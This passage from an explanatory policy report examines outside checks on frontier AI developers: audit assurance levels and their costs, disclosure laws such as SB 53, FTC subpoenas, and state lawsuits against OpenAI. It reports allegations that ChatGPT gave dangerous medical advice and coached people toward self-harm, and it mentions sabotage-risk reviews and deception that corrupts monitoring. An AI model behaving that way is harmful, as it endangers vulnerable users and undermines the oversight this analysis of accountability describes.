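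Brundage and colleagues define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. Their cost figures are loose estimates.

| Level | Time and cost | What it could find | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Differences between documents and practice; deliberate concealment |
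| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Careless practices; selective reporting of good results | Undisclosed training of models; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; several million dollars a year | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

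At the lowest level, auditors largely take the company's word. They might test a model for three weeks and report that they found no evidence that it could reliably assist with new kinds of cyberattack. At the second level, they would repeat a sample of the company's own tests, interview staff from several departments, and check that customers receive the model the auditors examined, which outsiders struggle to determine from a sample of text. The paper recommends the lowest level for frontier AI in general and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. It counts METR's review of an Anthropic report on sabotage risk among the first audits at the lowest level, and says that the two highest levels are not yet feasible.

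Cost is not a convincing reason to avoid the first two levels, since a $1 million audit divided among 700 million users costs less than a fifth of a cent each. Deciding who should pay is harder. Brundage and colleagues would let the audited company pay at the first two levels and require someone else to pay from the third level up. At the first two levels, they rely on disclosure of financial ties, limits on moving between the AI and auditing industries, and standard contracts that discourage companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Pollution audits in Gujarat became more truthful once plants no longer chose or paid their auditors. This suggests that independent payment should start before the third level, though payment was only one of several changes in Gujarat.

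Some of the paper's many authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems, including METR, Apollo Research and the AI Underwriting Company, so they could benefit if companies bought more audits. They are also among the few people who have done this work. The paper warns that audits could become a box-ticking exercise and proposes a non-profit body to hold auditors to account, with standards that the government would have to approve.

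Even a thorough audit cannot remove the developer's uncertainty. At the third level, the remaining doubts include unknown weaknesses in the best available alignment techniques. An auditor who sees everything the developer sees might still make the same mistakes. Companies would also be able to fix problems before the auditor published its findings. This makes the product safer, but a user who reads only the final report may never learn how many problems there were.

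### Disclosure laws

Governments have begun to require some of the information that auditors would want. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents to the state. It also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about what Brundage and colleagues expect a moderate audit to cost.

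The ban on false statements exempts those that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. Without this exception, a developer might say as little as possible about its tests. But the exception also means that a prosecutor has to show what the company knew or should have known, and the company holds most of that evidence.

New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, and the European Union's AI Act places duties on developers of general-purpose models, supported by a voluntary code of practice. Brundage and colleagues compared which risks these rules cover. The European code fully covers misuse, unintended behaviour and information security. The two American laws fully cover only information security, and partly cover misuse and unintended behaviour. Neither American law covers "emergent social phenomena", the paper's term for harms such as emotional dependence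 on a chatbot or encouragement of self-harm. The European code covers these in part. Someone who confides in a chatbot every night might reasonably care more about these harms than about a cyberattack.

Developers write and pay for the documents that these laws require. The public can read the published versions, from which companies may remove trade secrets and sensitive security details. Incident reports go to officials. The published versions give outsiders more specific promises to check, and a penalty gives companies a reason to be careful. But a company cannot report an incident it has not noticed, and Anthropic did not notice the January incident until August.

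### Investigators with subpoenas

The US Federal Trade Commission can require a developer to hand over files. In October 2026 it subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, as a spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. The investigation had begun that summer. An unnamed source cited in Curi (2026), *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*, said each demand ran to more than 50 pages and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies.

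That combination would let investigators compare what a company told customers with what its staff knew, which no outside researcher can do. Taxpayers fund the work, so the investigators don't depend on fees from the company they are examining. The agency can act against practices it considers unfair or deceptive, and had already made three companies delete personal data and the algorithms they had trained on it. King and colleagues noted that, as of 2025, it had not taken action against any large developer of language models over privacy.

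On 26 October the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) reports that a spokesperson said individuals at other AI companies had also received demands, but confirmed only Anthropic by name. Anthropic had warned investors that it would probably continue to face disproportionate government scrutiny. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, but agencies do choose their targets, and users of other developers' systems learn very little from an investigation of one company.

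State prosecutors are making similar comparisons. Eight states sued OpenAI in separate cases that month (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). Iowa alleged that ChatGPT gave dangerous medical advice and coached people to hurt themselves or others, and its attorney general accused the company of lying to the public. OpenAI replied that it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. These cases concern the social harms that California's SB 53 leaves out, so general consumer law may cover more than the laws written for AI.

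None of this has yet produced a finding, and enforcement is slow. Amazon settled the Alexa case in 2023, about four years after it had stopped keeping the transcripts of deleted recordings. An AI company may replace its model several times before a similar case ends. Subpoenas work best against a company that knew its assurance was false, because someone probably wrote that down. If nobody at the company knew, its files will contain only the same mistaken assurance that customers received, and investigators would have to test the model to find the fault.
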